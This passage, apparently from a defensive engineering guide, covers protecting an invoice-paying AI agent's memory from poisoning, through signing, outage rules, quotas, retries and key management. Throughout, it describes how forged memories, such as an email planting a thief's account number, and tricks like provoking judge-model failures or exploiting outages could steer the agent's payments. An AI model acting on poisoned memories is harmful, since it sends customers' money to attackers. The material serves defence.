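A sanitising defence in the *MemPoison* tests balanced accuracy and protection better. The agent answered 93% of ordinary tasks correctly, but poisoned memories still steered 27% of its responses in the attack tests, compared with 55–67% for undefended agents. With the defence, the rate ranged from 8% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the hardest.

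*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) argues that an attacker can earn a high score just by sounding confident. It proposes limiting the score by the record's origin:

trust = min(score for origin, score for content).

If the forged email about account 9902 scores 1.0 for content and 0.2 for origin, its trust is 0.2, the lower of the two scores. This cap helps against persuasive forgeries, but a genuine record with a low content score still gets low trust, even if its origin score is high.

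Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also lower the trust score as a record ages, which causes false rejections that a short test would not reveal. If the score halves every 90 days and the threshold is 0.5, even a record that started at 1.0 becomes unusable after 90 days. With 116 days of records in the store, the invoice service would lose 22% of them. A customer who pays a supplier once a year would have to provide the account number every time.

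### Measuring false rejections before enforcing the check

An operator can find most of these problems by having the program check every record and log what it would have done, but let every record through. For each record the program would have rejected, the log should contain the record's identifier, the score, the reason, the version of the check, and whether the turn proposed a payment.

During a trial of a few days, the script that imports supplier lists twice a year may not run, and old records may not be read. Checking the entire store once covers both cases. At 82 µs per local signature, checking 10 million records takes about 14 minutes on one processor core, plus the time to read them from the database. Using a judge model to check the same records would cost about $6,300 at the price per call used earlier.

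Some of the rejections in the log may be justified, so someone has to review a random sample to estimate how many are false. Suppose the check would have rejected 20,000 reads in a day, and reviewers find that 70% of the sampled rejections were of legitimate records. That makes about 14,000 false rejections in 13.8 million reads, or 0.1%. The reviewers should sample rejections rather than distinct records, because wrongly rejecting a record 50 times a day does more harm than rejecting it once.

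They should also look at some accepted records. In the Gemini run, the scores seemed to separate good and bad records perfectly, and Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found the failure only when they read what the agent had stored.

One overall rate isn't enough to decide whether to enforce the check. For the invoice service, the number of affected payments matters most.

The service remains exposed while a check only logs failures. Tags produce few false rejections when the encoding and keys are in order, so after a clean pass over the store, the operator can start holding payments that involve a record with a failed tag, while still only logging the verdicts of less certain checks. The program should save those verdicts with the records, because a poisoned note that arrives during the logging period could otherwise remain usable after enforcement begins.

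A trial like this can't show what happens after a rejection. When a write check in Bhowmik's study blocked a single turn of one conversation, it changed the memories the agent formed afterwards, and only 31% of the agent's answers still matched the undefended agent's word for word. The next step is therefore to enforce the check for perhaps 1% of customers. A false rejection rate of 0.1% would then affect about 138 turns a day, few enough for staff to examine each one.

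The operator needs to repeat the trial after changing the agent's model. In the PerMIT tests, the same small verifier rejected 9% of legitimate requests with one agent model and 34% with another.

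## Keeping the agent working when a check cannot run

The program needs a separate rule for when a check cannot run. A failed tag is evidence that a record has changed, but there is no evidence either way when the key service doesn't answer or refuses calls because the operator has exceeded a quota, the log is offline, or a judge model times out. The rule determines whether the agent also stops working in these cases.

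### How outages add up

Suppose the invoice agent works 99.9% of the time on its own, and so does its key service. Thirty days have 43,200 minutes, so each is down for about 43 of them. If the agent can do nothing without the key service, it works only while both are up. When the two fail independently, the share of time is

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001,

or 99.8%, and downtime doubles to 86 minutes. The extra 43 minutes affect about 51,800 turns, of which 518 propose a payment. With a log, a judge and a separate database in the same chain, each at 99.9%, the five together reach 99.5% and are down for 3.6 hours.

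Services that share a network, a region or a login system often fail together. When the agent and the key service do so, their outages overlap, which reduces total downtime. If they always failed at the same moments, the total would stay at 43 minutes. However, shared failures make backups less effective. Two independent key services, either of which is enough on its own, would both be down for only 2.6 seconds in 30 days. If a tenth of each one's downtime had a common cause, both would be down for 4.3 minutes, 100 times as long.

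A single outage can also last much longer than the average monthly downtime. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes an October 2025 failure of DynamoDB, a database service. Two automated processes updated its network addresses in an unlucky order and left its main address empty. Programs couldn't make new connections to the database for 172 minutes, about as much downtime as 99.9% availability allows in four months. Services that depended on DynamoDB had trouble for more than 14 hours.

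AWS's token service, which issues temporary credentials, returned errors in two periods of about an hour and a half each. AWS doesn't mention its key service in this account, but a program whose credentials expired during those periods might have been unable to call the key service even if it was running normally. A second region isn't always a safe backup. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, couldn't use one common type of login to run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up user groups in Northern Virginia.

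An operator should list what each check depends on, including credentials and address lookups, and plan for an outage of several hours.

### What the agent may do in the meantime

| Response | Agents it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed: stop the turn | Unattended agents that pay, delete or run code, if the work can wait | Every outage of the check stops the agent |
| Fail open: use the records unchecked | Agents without sensitive tools whose memory holds only matters of taste | An attacker waits for an outage or causes one |
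| Answer without memory | General assistants that mostly get self-contained questions | The agent forgets corrections and restrictions |
| Use recently verified records | Agents that return to the same few records, such as a coding assistant on one project | A newer record or a withdrawn key goes unnoticed |
| Allow only harmless actions | Agents that both answer questions and act | Held actions pile up, and people may act on a wrong answer |

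Failing closed is easy to build and reason about. An agent that pays a batch of invoices every night loses little if it starts three hours late. For a customer-facing agent, failing closed would reject about 206,000 turns in a 172-minute outage, although only about 2,060 of them would have proposed a payment.

**Failing open**, or paying on unchecked records when a check cannot run, costs more than it appears to because attackers can exploit outages. Suppose delaying a legitimate payment costs $5 and sending one to a thief costs $10,000. Failing open then costs less on average than delaying payments, as long as fewer than one in 2,000 payments relies on a false record. The share is probably far lower in normal times. But an attacker who has already changed Harlow Print's account number needs only one outage at the right moment, and an attacker who can cause the outage can choose that moment.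 The average share of false records is therefore a poor guide to the risk of that payment.

The case for failing open is stronger when a missing record does more harm than a false one and a person can check the record. An agent that prepares notes for a nurse should show an allergy it couldn't verify, with a clear warning, because the nurse can ask the patient.

**Answering without memory** keeps tampered records out of the prompt, but it also leaves out untampered records that restrict the agent, such as "never pay a new supplier without calling me". Such rules belong in the program's settings, where they apply whether or not memory is available. During the outage, the agent should also stop saving conclusions about what it can't find. If it saves "Harlow Print has no account on file", that false record will get a valid tag afterwards.

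**Recently verified records** can come from the cache that the service may already have for speed. But even a cache with 90% of the records that the agent reads leaves 57% of turns missing at least one. If the program normally discards verdicts after an hour, it will also have no verdicts left for most of a three-hour outage. While the key service is down, the program could accept verdicts up to a day old for answering questions and keep the one-hour limit for payments.

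**Allowing only harmless actions**, combined with the cache, fits the invoice service best. The agent answers from records it has recently verified, leaves out the others and tells the customer that some information is unavailable. It queues payments. A key-service outage now delays only one turn in a hundred, so the loss over 30 days falls from the equivalent of 86 minutes to about 43.6 minutes. These figures count only refused or delayed turns, and some of the other turns will get a less complete answer.

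### Checks that need no call

The program can check a digital signature with a copy of the public key, so it can keep verifying old records while the key service is down. An HMAC check needs the secret key. If that key never leaves the service, as with AWS's HMAC keys, the program can't run any HMAC checks during an outage. Keeping a secret data key in the program's memory lets checks continue through short outages, but a server that starts or restarts during the outage won't have the key.

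This is a better reason to choose signatures than speed. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but the program must protect it from replacement, because an attacker who swaps it for their own can get false records accepted. Shipping the key with the program's code is safer than storing it in the memory database. The operator may also withdraw the key after the program has stored it, so the program should fetch the list of withdrawn keys whenever it can and hold payments when its copy of the list gets too old.

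Signing new records still needs the private key, so in 172 minutes the invoice service writes 10,320 records that it can't sign. It can save them as pending and use them only within the session that produced them, where the customer's message is still in the prompt.

The program can also check old records during an outage of the Merkle log if it has a local copy of the root and the tree's stored hashes. With these, it can prove that a record was in the log when the copy was made. The copy lacks later entries, so an account number that the customer has since replaced may look current.

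Checking with stored keys removes the dependence on a live service, but a single failure can still affect every record at once. Firefox checks add-on signatures locally, against a root certificate that ships with the browser. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons were linked to that root through the same intermediate certificate. When that certificate expired, Firefox disabled most of the add-ons, although nobody had altered them.

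The failure spread gradually because each copy of Firefox repeats the check about every 24 hours, on its own schedule. Before they had a repair, Mozilla's engineers used this delay to send out an update that stopped Firefox from repeating the check, so users whose add-ons had passed the day before kept them. An agent that relies on recently verified records when a check cannot run applies the same idea.

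The repair was a new certificate with the same name and public key, which made the existing signatures valid again without re-signing. It took almost nine hours to send out and another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. The root key was offline in a secure location, so an engineer had to drive there, and each incorrectly issued certificate added an hour or two of testing. Keeping the root key offline is sound practice, but it slows repairs, so an operator should include the drive in any estimate of recovery time.

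According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), the team that ran the signing system knew the expiry date was coming but wrongly believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. After an earlier incident, engineers had switched off date checks for one kind of certificate, but not for intermediate certificates. The hasty repair also caused new defects. Mozilla released eight versions of the corrective add-on and six browser updates, some for older versions of Firefox and others to fix earlier fixes.

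### Staying below the key service's quota

A key service can reject calls even when it is running. AWS, for example, rejects calls above a per-second limit set for each account and region. If the invoice service verifies 160 records and tags one each second, it makes 161 calls in that second.

| Operation in AWS's key service | Default limit per second | Share that 161 calls use |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC tags, most regions | 10,000 | 1.6% |
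| HMAC tags, six regions, including Frankfurt and London | 20,000 | 0.8% |
| HMAC tags, Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland | 100,000 | 0.16% |
| Elliptic-curve signatures | 1,000 | 16% |

The service could grow 62-fold, to about 1,240 turns a second, before it reached the lowest limit for tags. If the key service made and verified signatures instead, the limit would be reached at 124 turns a second. Verifying signatures locally would leave the key service only the one write a second to sign.

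These figures hold only if nothing else in the account uses the quota. HMAC calls share it with encryption and decryption under symmetric keys, including calls that other AWS products make on the customer's behalf. If a colleague's nightly job reads 9,900 encrypted files a second from AWS's file storage, each with its own call to the key service, the job and the memory checks together exceed 10,000 calls a second, and some of the checks can't run. When a key belongs to another account, AWS counts each call against the quota of the account that makes it. Running the agent in its own account therefore gives it a separate quota, even if the key stays in the original account.

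The operator can also cause the problem by running a bulk check too fast. Checking all 10 million records at full speed would use up the quota. At 1,000 records a second, the check takes 2.8 hours and leaves room for normal traffic.

Older guides may give lower limits, because AWS (2024) doubled the defaults in July 2024. Some worked examples on AWS's current page still use smaller numbers than the table above them. The AWS console shows the limit that applies to the account, and the operator can set an alarm there to go off before AWS starts rejecting calls. AWS can raise most of these limits on request, including those in the table, but that takes preparation and won't help during an incident.

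### Timeouts, retries and the rush after recovery

A program that waits too long for an optional check can bring down the whole agent. Suppose 20 turns start every second and each normally takes 2 seconds. With a 30-second timeout, each turn takes 32 seconds during an outage, and the number in progress at once rises from 40 to 640. If the servers can hold only 200, they are full after ten seconds, and even customers whose questions need no memory can't get an answer.

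AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* reports that users waited tens of seconds to log in to the AWS console during an outage in September 2015. The login process included a call that relied on the failed database. Login could have gone ahead without the result, but the call's timeout was too long. AWS was already testing a shorter timeout when the outage began.

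A timeout that is too short turns slow answers into failures. With the half-second delays assumed earlier, at least one check times out in 7.7% of turns if the program gives up after 100 ms. Retrying once reduces this to 0.08%, if the second call is no more likely to be slow than the first. The agent then waits at most 200 ms before it applies the outage rule.

Retries make an overload worse, and they multiply when several layers of software each add their own. If the vendor's library tries three times and the program calls the library three times, 160 verifications a second become 1,440 calls a second, which is above the limit for elliptic-curve operations. If the agent's framework then repeats the whole turn up to three times, the number can reach 4,320.

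The 2015 AWS outage began with a brief network fault, after which many storage servers requested their data assignments from a central service at the same time. The responses had grown so large that many requests timed out, and the servers retried. The load stayed so high that AWS's engineers couldn't add capacity until they paused the requests. About 55% of customers' database requests were failing at that stage, and normal service returned nearly five hours after the network fault.

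To limit the damage, the invoice service should allow retries in only one layer and cap them at, say, 10% of normal calls, or 16 a second. It also needs a circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a service once most of them fail. While the breaker is open, the program applies its outage rule immediately and sends a single test call every few seconds. When those calls succeed, it gradually resumes normal checks.

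Recovery brings a second peak in load. After 172 minutes, 10,320 records are waiting for a tag. Sending them all in the first second would alone exceed the lowest AWS limit. Sending 50 a second empties the queue in three and a half minutes. Releasing the roughly 2,060 held payments at five a second takes about seven minutes and adds 40 verifications a second.

After the outage, the program needs to remove duplicate requests first, so that a customer who asked for the same payment three times ends up with one payment. It should then retrieve and verify the records again for each payment, because the account number may have changed while the payment was waiting.

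AWS's outage of October 2025 continued long after the original fault for a similar reason. Once the database was back, the system that manages physical servers tried to renew its connections to all of them. There were so many that each attempt expired before finishing, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted selected machines to clear the queues, and the connections were restored about three hours after the database.

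### When the judge doesn't answer

MemLineage uses a judge model to weight its links. When the judge fails to answer because of a lost connection, a timeout or an error at the model provider, the program gives the link what Ouyang and Hou call "a low edge weight that triggers safety". But under their own trust rule, a low weight has the opposite effect, because a record without any strong link counts as fully trusted.

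Suppose the judge is down when the agent saves a note with account 9902 from the forged email. If the substitute weight is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3, the program ignores the note's link to the email. The note then counts as trusted, and the gate lets the payment through.

Ouyang and Hou don't say what the substitute weight is. Any positive weight would preserve the warning at a threshold of 0, so the claim could be true for that setting, but a weight of 0 would lose the warning at every threshold. Their test of weak links shows the effect of a low weight without a judge error. With a threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded when the link to the outside source had a weight of 0.2 and failed when it had 0.5. The scripted judge in these tests always returns a weight, so the tests don't cover the error path.

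Ouyang and Hou call the default the conservative choice when they define it, but in their discussion they acknowledge that it is the most permissive one for the gate, and that an attacker who gets the judge to score every source low can get past the gate. They don't extend this point to judge errors, which have the same result. An attacker might cause such an error on purpose, for instance with text that the provider's content filter refuses, if the program receives the refusal as a provider error.

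The note about account 9902 also stays mislabelled as trusted after the judge is running again, because the weights and the trust level are part of the signed record. Later notes can inherit that status.

A safer program gives every source a weight of 1 when the judge fails, and marks the new record to be judged again later. In 43 minutes the invoice service writes about 2,590 records. On the earlier assumption that 5% of the records in each prompt are untrusted, 34% of the new ones, or about 870, would temporarily be unusable for payments. Judging all 2,590 afterwards, at five a second, takes under nine minutes. As alternatives, Ouyang and Hou suggest combining several ways of setting the weights or adopting the stricter default, under which a record without a strong link can't justify a payment.

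### Wrong answers from a broken check

A faulty service may return invalid data instead of an error. During the outage of October 2025, AWS's support site switched to another region as planned. The site used account details from another system and was designed to work without them if that system failed to respond. The system instead returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

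A key service that suddenly reports every tag as invalid would have the same effect on the invoice agent. To tell a broken check from a damaged record, the program can run the check on two test records, one intact and one deliberately altered. If the check accepts the intact record and rejects the altered one, it is working, and a rejected customer record deserves investigation. If either result is wrong, the program should treat the check as unavailable.

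Counting rejections can't replace this test. If the program assumed the check was broken whenever more than half of all records failed, an attacker with access to the database could put the agent into outage mode by damaging most of the records. The attacker would gain from this only if outage mode were more permissive, which is another reason to keep payments blocked in it.

### Switching a check off

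Disabling verification altogether in an emergency can backfire, as it did for Slack in 2021. The company was adding signatures to its entries in DNS, the system that translates names such as slack.com into network addresses. Under this scheme, called DNSSEC, Slack signs its entries, and a separate record in the .com directory makes other companies' lookup servers require those signatures.

Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* explains that some users lost access soon after the notice appeared. Slack withdrew the notice and, when nothing had improved after almost an hour, removed the signatures too. Many lookup servers had saved the notice, which they could keep for up to 24 hours, so they still required signatures and rejected every answer for slack.com. The outage lasted 24 hours and affected fewer than 1% of online users.

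Slack couldn't simply restore the signatures, because its hosting provider would have generated a new signing key that didn't match what the lookup servers expected. The order of steps also matters for agent memory. Suppose each server of the invoice service saves the setting "reject untagged records" for an hour. If the operator turns off tagging and that setting at the same time, servers with the old setting will reject up to 3,600 new records. The operator should first tell the servers to stop requiring tags, wait until the last saved setting has expired, and only then stop making tags. The old keys must remain available throughout.

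A narrow exception is safer than a switch that turns off all checks. Tinka (2021) noted on a mailing list for network operators that some large lookup services suspend signature checks for a single broken domain. Another operator on the list preferred to clear its own saved entries once Slack had fixed the fault. For the invoice service, an exception might cover one import script for two hours and exclude payment details. It should end automatically, because people may forget to remove it after the crisis.

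### Testing the outage rules

The operator can test these rules by fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures in a controlled setting. Each test needs an altered record in the store, with account 9902 in place of 4471, and a request that retrieves that record. A test passes only if the agent makes no payment to 9902 and still answers ordinary questions.

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen in the invoice service |
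|---|---|---|
| Key service unreachable | Block its address for ten minutes | Turns take at most 0.2 seconds longer, and the extra wait ends when the circuit breaker opens |
| Key service slow | Delay every reply by 30 seconds | About 40 turns stay in progress, far from 640 |
| Quota used up | Use a stand-in service that refuses calls above a set rate | Retries stay below 16 a second |
| Credentials expire | Block the token service until they run out | The agent applies the same rule as for an unreachable key service |
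| Server restarts without keys | Restart it while the key service is blocked | The server checks signatures with the stored public key or leaves records out |
| Check returns nonsense | Report every tag as invalid, then every tag as valid | The two test records expose the fault both times |
| Judge fails | Return timeouts and refusals while the agent saves the forged email | The new note counts as untrusted |
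| Key or certificate expires | Set a test server's clock past the date | An alarm has gone off well before the date |
| Servers hold old settings | Switch the tag requirement off on half the servers | No server rejects new records during the change |
| Service recovers | Restore the key service with 10,320 records and 2,060 payments waiting | Each payment goes out once, and current turns don't slow down |

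The clock test comes from *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), which found that each team involved had its own assumption about which dates Firefox checked, and that nobody had compared these assumptions. Before each test, the engineers who run the agent, the key service and the memory store should therefore separately write down what they expect to happen. Any disagreement is a useful finding, even before anyone causes the fault.

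The test data should include every kind of record in the live store. Slack had introduced DNSSEC without trouble on all its public domains except slack.com, the only one with a wildcard entry, which covers all names that have no entry of their own. A fault in the provider's handling of wildcard entries caused the first errors on slack.com, although Slack's monitoring reported success there. In the invoice service, the equivalent might be records from the script that someone runs twice a year, or records older than the tagging scheme.

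Another test should switch off everything in a region at once, including the log-in system, the monitoring and the documents that describe the emergency procedure. Staff then check whether they can still reach the circuit breaker and the payment queue. During the AWS outage of October 2025, some customers could not sign in to the console or open a support case.

The operator should run these tests on a copy of the service first and later on a small share of live traffic, with someone ready to stop them. A few runs are enough to test a fixed rule, such as the judge's substitute weight, but finding faults that depend on timing takes many more. The October 2025 outage, for example, started with a conflict between two processes that occurred only because one was unusually slow. A fault that appears in one run in a hundred has a 63% chance of showing up in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 300, so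 the recovery test in particular should run automatically, with random delays, after every change to the program.

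## Building signing into every write and managing the keys

Computing time is a small part of the burden of signing. Most of the work is finding everything that writes to memory, specifying exactly which bytes to sign, and keeping the right keys for as long as anyone may read the records.

### Finding every write path

| Write path | Example in the invoice service | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| User requests | A customer reports Harlow Print's new account | The server, after checking the customer's login |
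| Tools | The agent saves a payment date from the bank | The program that called the tool, naming the tool |
| Other agents | A customer's purchasing agent sends supplier details | The sending agent signs its message, and the server signs the record as "outside agent" |
| Summarising jobs | A nightly job merges the notes on each supplier | The job, with the worst trust level among its sources |
| Imports | A script loads supplier lists twice a year | The script, with its own key |
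| Administrators' edits | An employee corrects a typo | The editing tool, naming the employee |
| Restored backups | Last week's records return after a disk failure | Nobody, because the original signatures must still work |

*SMSR* calls any path that avoids the signing server a bypass, but an attacker can exploit such a path only if the program accepts some unsigned records. If the program rejects them all, it also rejects legitimate records that arrive that way. If someone fixes this with an exception, such as accepting unsigned records marked "import", an attacker with database access can get a note about account 9902 accepted by marking it the same way.

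Database permissions are a better starting point than the program's code for an inventory of write paths, since even a forgotten script needs an account with write access. Once every write goes through the signer, the operator can remove write access from all other accounts. Testing this change on a copy of the service first shows which jobs would break.

The signer also needs rules about what it will sign. If it signs any text that reaches it, an intruder can get valid signatures without stealing a key. The signer should take the customer's and writer's identities from the authenticated connection, never from the text or the model's output.

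Chalef (2026), in *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, recommends a single write path owned by the application, in which the model proposes a memory and ordinary code decides whether to store it. Zep, which published the article on its blog, sells a memory service, but this advice applies to any store. Chalef prefers narrow operations with fixed fields to a general "remember this text" tool. For example, the invoice service could have an operation for account numbers that takes a supplier, a number and the source message, and rejects numbers from unconfirmed emails. Developers must write a new operation for each kind of memory.

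When a message comes from another agent, the server should verify the sender's signature and then store the record with the trust level of an outside source. *SMSR* requires the sending agent to sign its output but leaves the details to future work.

### Records that a managed service creates

In Amazon's AgentCore Memory, AWS rather than the application writes most long-term records. The application submits a conversation, and AWS extracts facts in the background and consolidates them with existing records. New records may take a minute or more to appear.

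Suppose the invoice service tags the customer's message about Harlow Print before submitting it. AgentCore might turn the message into "Pays Harlow Print at account ending 4471" and merge it with an older note about payment terms. The original tag won't match the new text. AWS recommends an HMAC tag but doesn't explain who should create it when consolidation produces the record. The operator has two main options.

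**Signing after the service writes a record.** AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory* (2026) introduced a message for every record the service creates or modifies. A signing program can listen for these messages, read each record and sign it. The signature proves that the record hasn't changed since the program read it, but not that the service's model summarised the conversation correctly.

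The signer must also avoid signing records created by an intruder. Someone with stolen credentials could create records directly, and these would appear in the same stream, so the operator has to restrict direct writes to a few known programs. If the signer stores its signature in the record's metadata, that change should trigger another notification, and the signer will sign the same record forever unless it skips its own edits. Storing signatures in a separate table avoids the loop, but the operator then has to keep the two stores consistent.

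Under AWS's *Self-managed strategy*, the operator runs the extraction and merging and uses AgentCore only for storage and retrieval. The operator's program can then sign each finished record before sending it. AWS's *BatchCreateMemoryRecords* request accepts metadata, which could hold the signature and the key's identifier. The request has no field for a permanent record ID, so the program should create its own, put it in the metadata and sign it with the rest of the record. The operator also has to maintain the extraction prompts, merging rules and error handling.

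With either option, the origin of the source conversation matters as much as the signature. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (AWS, 2026) describes how an application can set a metadata value that reaches the final extracted record unchanged. Previously, only a model could fill in the metadata on these records, so a forged email might have influenced its own label. Records with different values don't merge, so if the invoice service uses "customer" and "supplier email" as values, text from an email can't end up in a customer's record.

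A unique tag for each message would be a poor use of this feature because the service could never merge records from different messages. The origin label also needs its own signature, since someone with write access could change it later.

The inventory can go out of date without any change to the operator's code. On 8 September, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) announced a write path that creates long-term records without first storing a short-term event. A signer that traces each record to its event would find no event for these. AWS's *BatchUpdateMemoryRecords* describes another path, which can change the content and metadata of existing records. The operator should grant permission only for named operations, so that a new one stays blocked until someone has added it to the inventory.

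### Choosing the bytes to sign

A signature applies to a particular sequence of bytes, and the same record can have several. These two lines contain the same information:

```
{"supplier":"Harlow Print","account":"4471","session":112}
{"account":"4471","session":112,"supplier":"Harlow Print"}
```

A program reads the same three values from both lines, but the bytes are in a different order, so a signature made on the first line fails on the second.

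To prevent this, Ouyang and Hou use canonical CBOR, a compact binary format that fixes the order of the fields and the form of each number. In ordinary CBOR, the bytes 18 70 and 19 00 70 (in hexadecimal) both mean 112, but canonical CBOR permits only the shorter form.

Even with canonical CBOR, the program has to choose one way to represent accented letters before signing. The "ü" in a supplier's name such as Müller can be one character, which takes two bytes in UTF-8, or a "u" followed by a separate mark, which takes three. Timestamps can cause problems too. MemLineage records them in nanoseconds, but if the database keeps only microseconds, it drops the last three digits. The signature then stays valid only if those digits were all zero, which is true of about one record in a thousand.

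Another solution is to store the exact bytes that were signed. The program verifies those bytes and takes the record's text from them, so later changes in the database's formatting don't matter. Storing 10 million records this way takes 5 GB, assuming 500 bytes per record. The program must not verify the saved bytes and then show the model a separate, editable copy of the text.

The choice of fields to sign depends on what an attacker could gain by changing them. *SMSR* includes the content, session and time in its tag, but not the customer. Suppose the attacker is a customer of the invoice service and saves the note "Harlow Print: pay to account ending 9902" in their own account. The server tags it. If the attacker also has write access to the database, they can move the note into another customer's memory, and the tag will still match. The signed bytes should therefore include the customer's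 ID and the record's ID, along with the writer, the trust level and the links to earlier records.

Fields that change all the time are better left unsigned. If the service signed the time of each record's last use, it would have to sign 160 times a second instead of once. An attacker can change unsigned fields freely, so the program mustn't use them to decide what the agent may do.

### Signing the embedding

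An attacker can also hide a record without changing its text. If they replace the embedding of the note about account 4471 with one typical of holiday greetings, searches about Harlow Print no longer find the note, even though the signature on its text is still valid.

Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes to sign the embedding as well:

signature = Sign(hash of the text ‖ embedding ‖ time ‖ author).

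The program discards any record whose text or embedding has changed. This stops an attacker from moving a record within the search index, though they can still damage or delete it.

The drawback is that an embedding depends on the model that computed it. If the invoice service adopts a better embedding model, all 10 million embeddings change and their signatures fail. Signatures also fail if the service stores the same numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Mostafavi also recommends adding random noise to embeddings to protect private text, so the program has to add the noise before it signs.

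New signatures take little computing time compared with 10 million new embeddings. The bigger problem is that if a customer or another company's agent signed the original record with its own key, the operator can't sign the new version in that writer's name.

Each record can carry two signatures, so that a change of embedding model replaces only the second. The writer signs the text and its origin once. The indexing program then uses its own key to sign the record's ID, a hash of the text, the name of the embedding model and the embedding. Verifying both signatures on every read adds about 0.65 ms per turn for eight records. The operator could instead recompute a random sample of embeddings each night from the signed text and look for large differences. This adds less work to each read, but it will probably miss an attack that changes only one embedding.

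### Who holds which key

*SMSR* advises keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them, or in a secrets manager, which stores keys and hands them to authorised programs. A key written into the application's code would be in every copy of that code, including those on developers' computers.

In Ouyang and Hou's design, either the writer or the agent's server holds each writer's private key. Customers of an invoice service are unlikely to manage signing keys, so the server would sign for them. Such a signature proves that the server attributed the note to the customer, which is weaker evidence than the customer's own signature. Separate keys for the import script, the summarising job and the customer path still help if they are on different machines or the key service restricts who may use each one. An intruder who takes over the import script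 then can't sign as a customer.

Each record needs a key identifier so that the program can find the right key. A registry lists each identifier with its key, the writer it belongs to, and the dates and purposes for which it is valid. Without identifiers, the program has to try every key, and it can't distinguish a record with a missing key from an altered one.

Early on, registering an existing writer a second time in MemLineage's registry could overwrite the old key without warning. Registration now fails with an error in that case, and replacing a key requires a separate command.

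Ouyang and Hou warn that otherwise an attacker could attach their own key to an existing writer's identifier and claim the writer's old records. Swapping the key wouldn't be enough to do this, because the old signatures wouldn't match the new key. But it would make the writer's old records fail verification and let the attacker sign new ones in the writer's name, which is worse for the invoice service.

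Even the separate command can cause false rejections. MemLineage describes a registry with one public key per writer. If a routine replacement deletes the old key, all of that writer's earlier records fail verification. Giving each writer a permanent identifier and each key a separate identifier avoids this.

### Replacing keys on schedule

Replacing keys regularly, or rotating them, limits how many records depend on one key. *SMSR* recommends rotating keys every 30–90 days and accepts that each rotation invalidates all earlier memories. In the invoice service, the customer reports Harlow Print's account on 3 November, and the invoice arrives three weeks later. If the service rotates keys every 30 days and the note is equally likely to be written at any point in that cycle, the chance that a rotation will invalidate the note before the invoice arrives is 21/30, or 70%.

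| Rotation interval | Most records the agent can remember | Chance of losing a note within three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 604,800 | 100% |
| 30 days | 2.6 million | 70% |
| 90 days | 7.8 million | 23% |

With either HMAC or digital signatures, the operator can avoid this loss by keeping the old keys to verify old records or by signing those records again with the new key.

**Keeping old keys for verification** is the simpler method. A year of monthly rotation leaves 12 old public keys of 32 bytes each. The operator destroys each old private key, so the service can no longer sign with it. With HMAC, the retained key can still create tags, so only a rule in the program limits it to verification.

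A thief who copied an old key before the rotation can still use it to sign a note about account 9902 today and date it to last month. To block this, the operator can save a list of record hashes when it retires a key and accept only listed records under that key. The hashes for thirty days of writes would take up 83 MB and would have to be stored where the thief can't edit them. Saving a Merkle root of the hashes instead would take less protected storage, but the program would then need a proof for each record.

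**Re-signing** lets the operator retire the old key completely. For each record, the program verifies the old signature in 80.8 µs and makes a new one in 27.5 µs. At 108.3 µs per record, all 10 million take 18 minutes on one core, plus the time to read and write the database. With a key service, the job needs 20 million calls, which take 5.6 hours at an assumed 1,000 calls a second.

That rate would use AWS's entire default quota for elliptic-curve signatures. If the live service makes its 161 calls a second from the same quota, the job is left with 839 a second and takes 6.6 hours. Verifying signatures with public keys on the operator's own machines removes half of the job's calls and nearly all of the live service's, cutting the job to about 2.8 hours.

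The agent keeps running during the job, so the program has to accept both keys. If the job reads a note with account number 4471 and the customer then corrects the number, the job could undo the correction by writing back the old note with a fresh signature. To prevent this, the job should save its result only if the record hasn't changed since the job read it.

Re-signing also enlarges MemLineage's Merkle log, because each log entry is a hash of the record's ID and signature. Re-signing 10 million records adds 10 million entries, nearly four times as many as a month of ordinary writes. Keeping the old public keys is usually better for routine rotation. Re-signing makes more sense when the operator changes the encoding or the signature scheme.

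### When someone steals a key

A stolen key makes automatic re-signing dangerous. Suppose an intruder copies the customer-path key on 1 November and uses it to add a signed note about account 9902, backdated to September. The note passes verification, so if the operator responds to the theft by re-signing every record that passes, the forged note gets a signature from the new key. Once the old key is gone, the operator can't tell from the signature that the note was forged.

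The operator first has to stop signing with the stolen key and stop accepting new records signed with it. The operator then has to establish which records existed before the theft, but can't rely on the dates in the records, because the thief can write any date and sign it. The evidence has to come from somewhere the thief couldn't change, such as a log root saved on another system, an old backup or the customers' original messages.

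If the key was stolen 20 days before anyone noticed, the service wrote about 1.73 million records in that time. The operator can re-sign the other 8.27 million if they match the earlier log. It has to compare the recent ones with their source messages, and the agent shouldn't use them to justify payments until that is done. If 1% of the recent records contain account numbers, staff have 17,280 to check against customers' messages or a supplier register. If nobody can date the theft, the operator has to check every record written since the key was last known to be safe.

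*SMSR* suggests rotating signing keys every seven days or less to limit the damage from a compromised signer. A stolen key would then work for at most a week, because each rotation disables the old key, but the agent would also lose all its memories each time. An operator who keeps old keys needs the list of hashes from each rotation to get the same protection. Neither method helps while the attacker still has access, since they can copy the new key or request signatures with it.

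A key service that never releases the key can also log every request for a signature. The operator expects the invoice service to request 86,400 signatures a day and can match each logged request to a legitimate write. Unmatched requests are evidence of forged records, unless the intruder also controls the program that reports the legitimate writes.

### Signing memory that already exists

A service that adds signing after months of use has a store full of unsigned records. Signing 10 million of them locally takes about 4.6 minutes, but the signature can't show whether someone altered a record before it was signed. The operator should use a separate migration key and label the records "origin unconfirmed", so that nobody later mistakes them for records signed when they were written.

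The order of the steps matters:

1. Make every write path sign new records.
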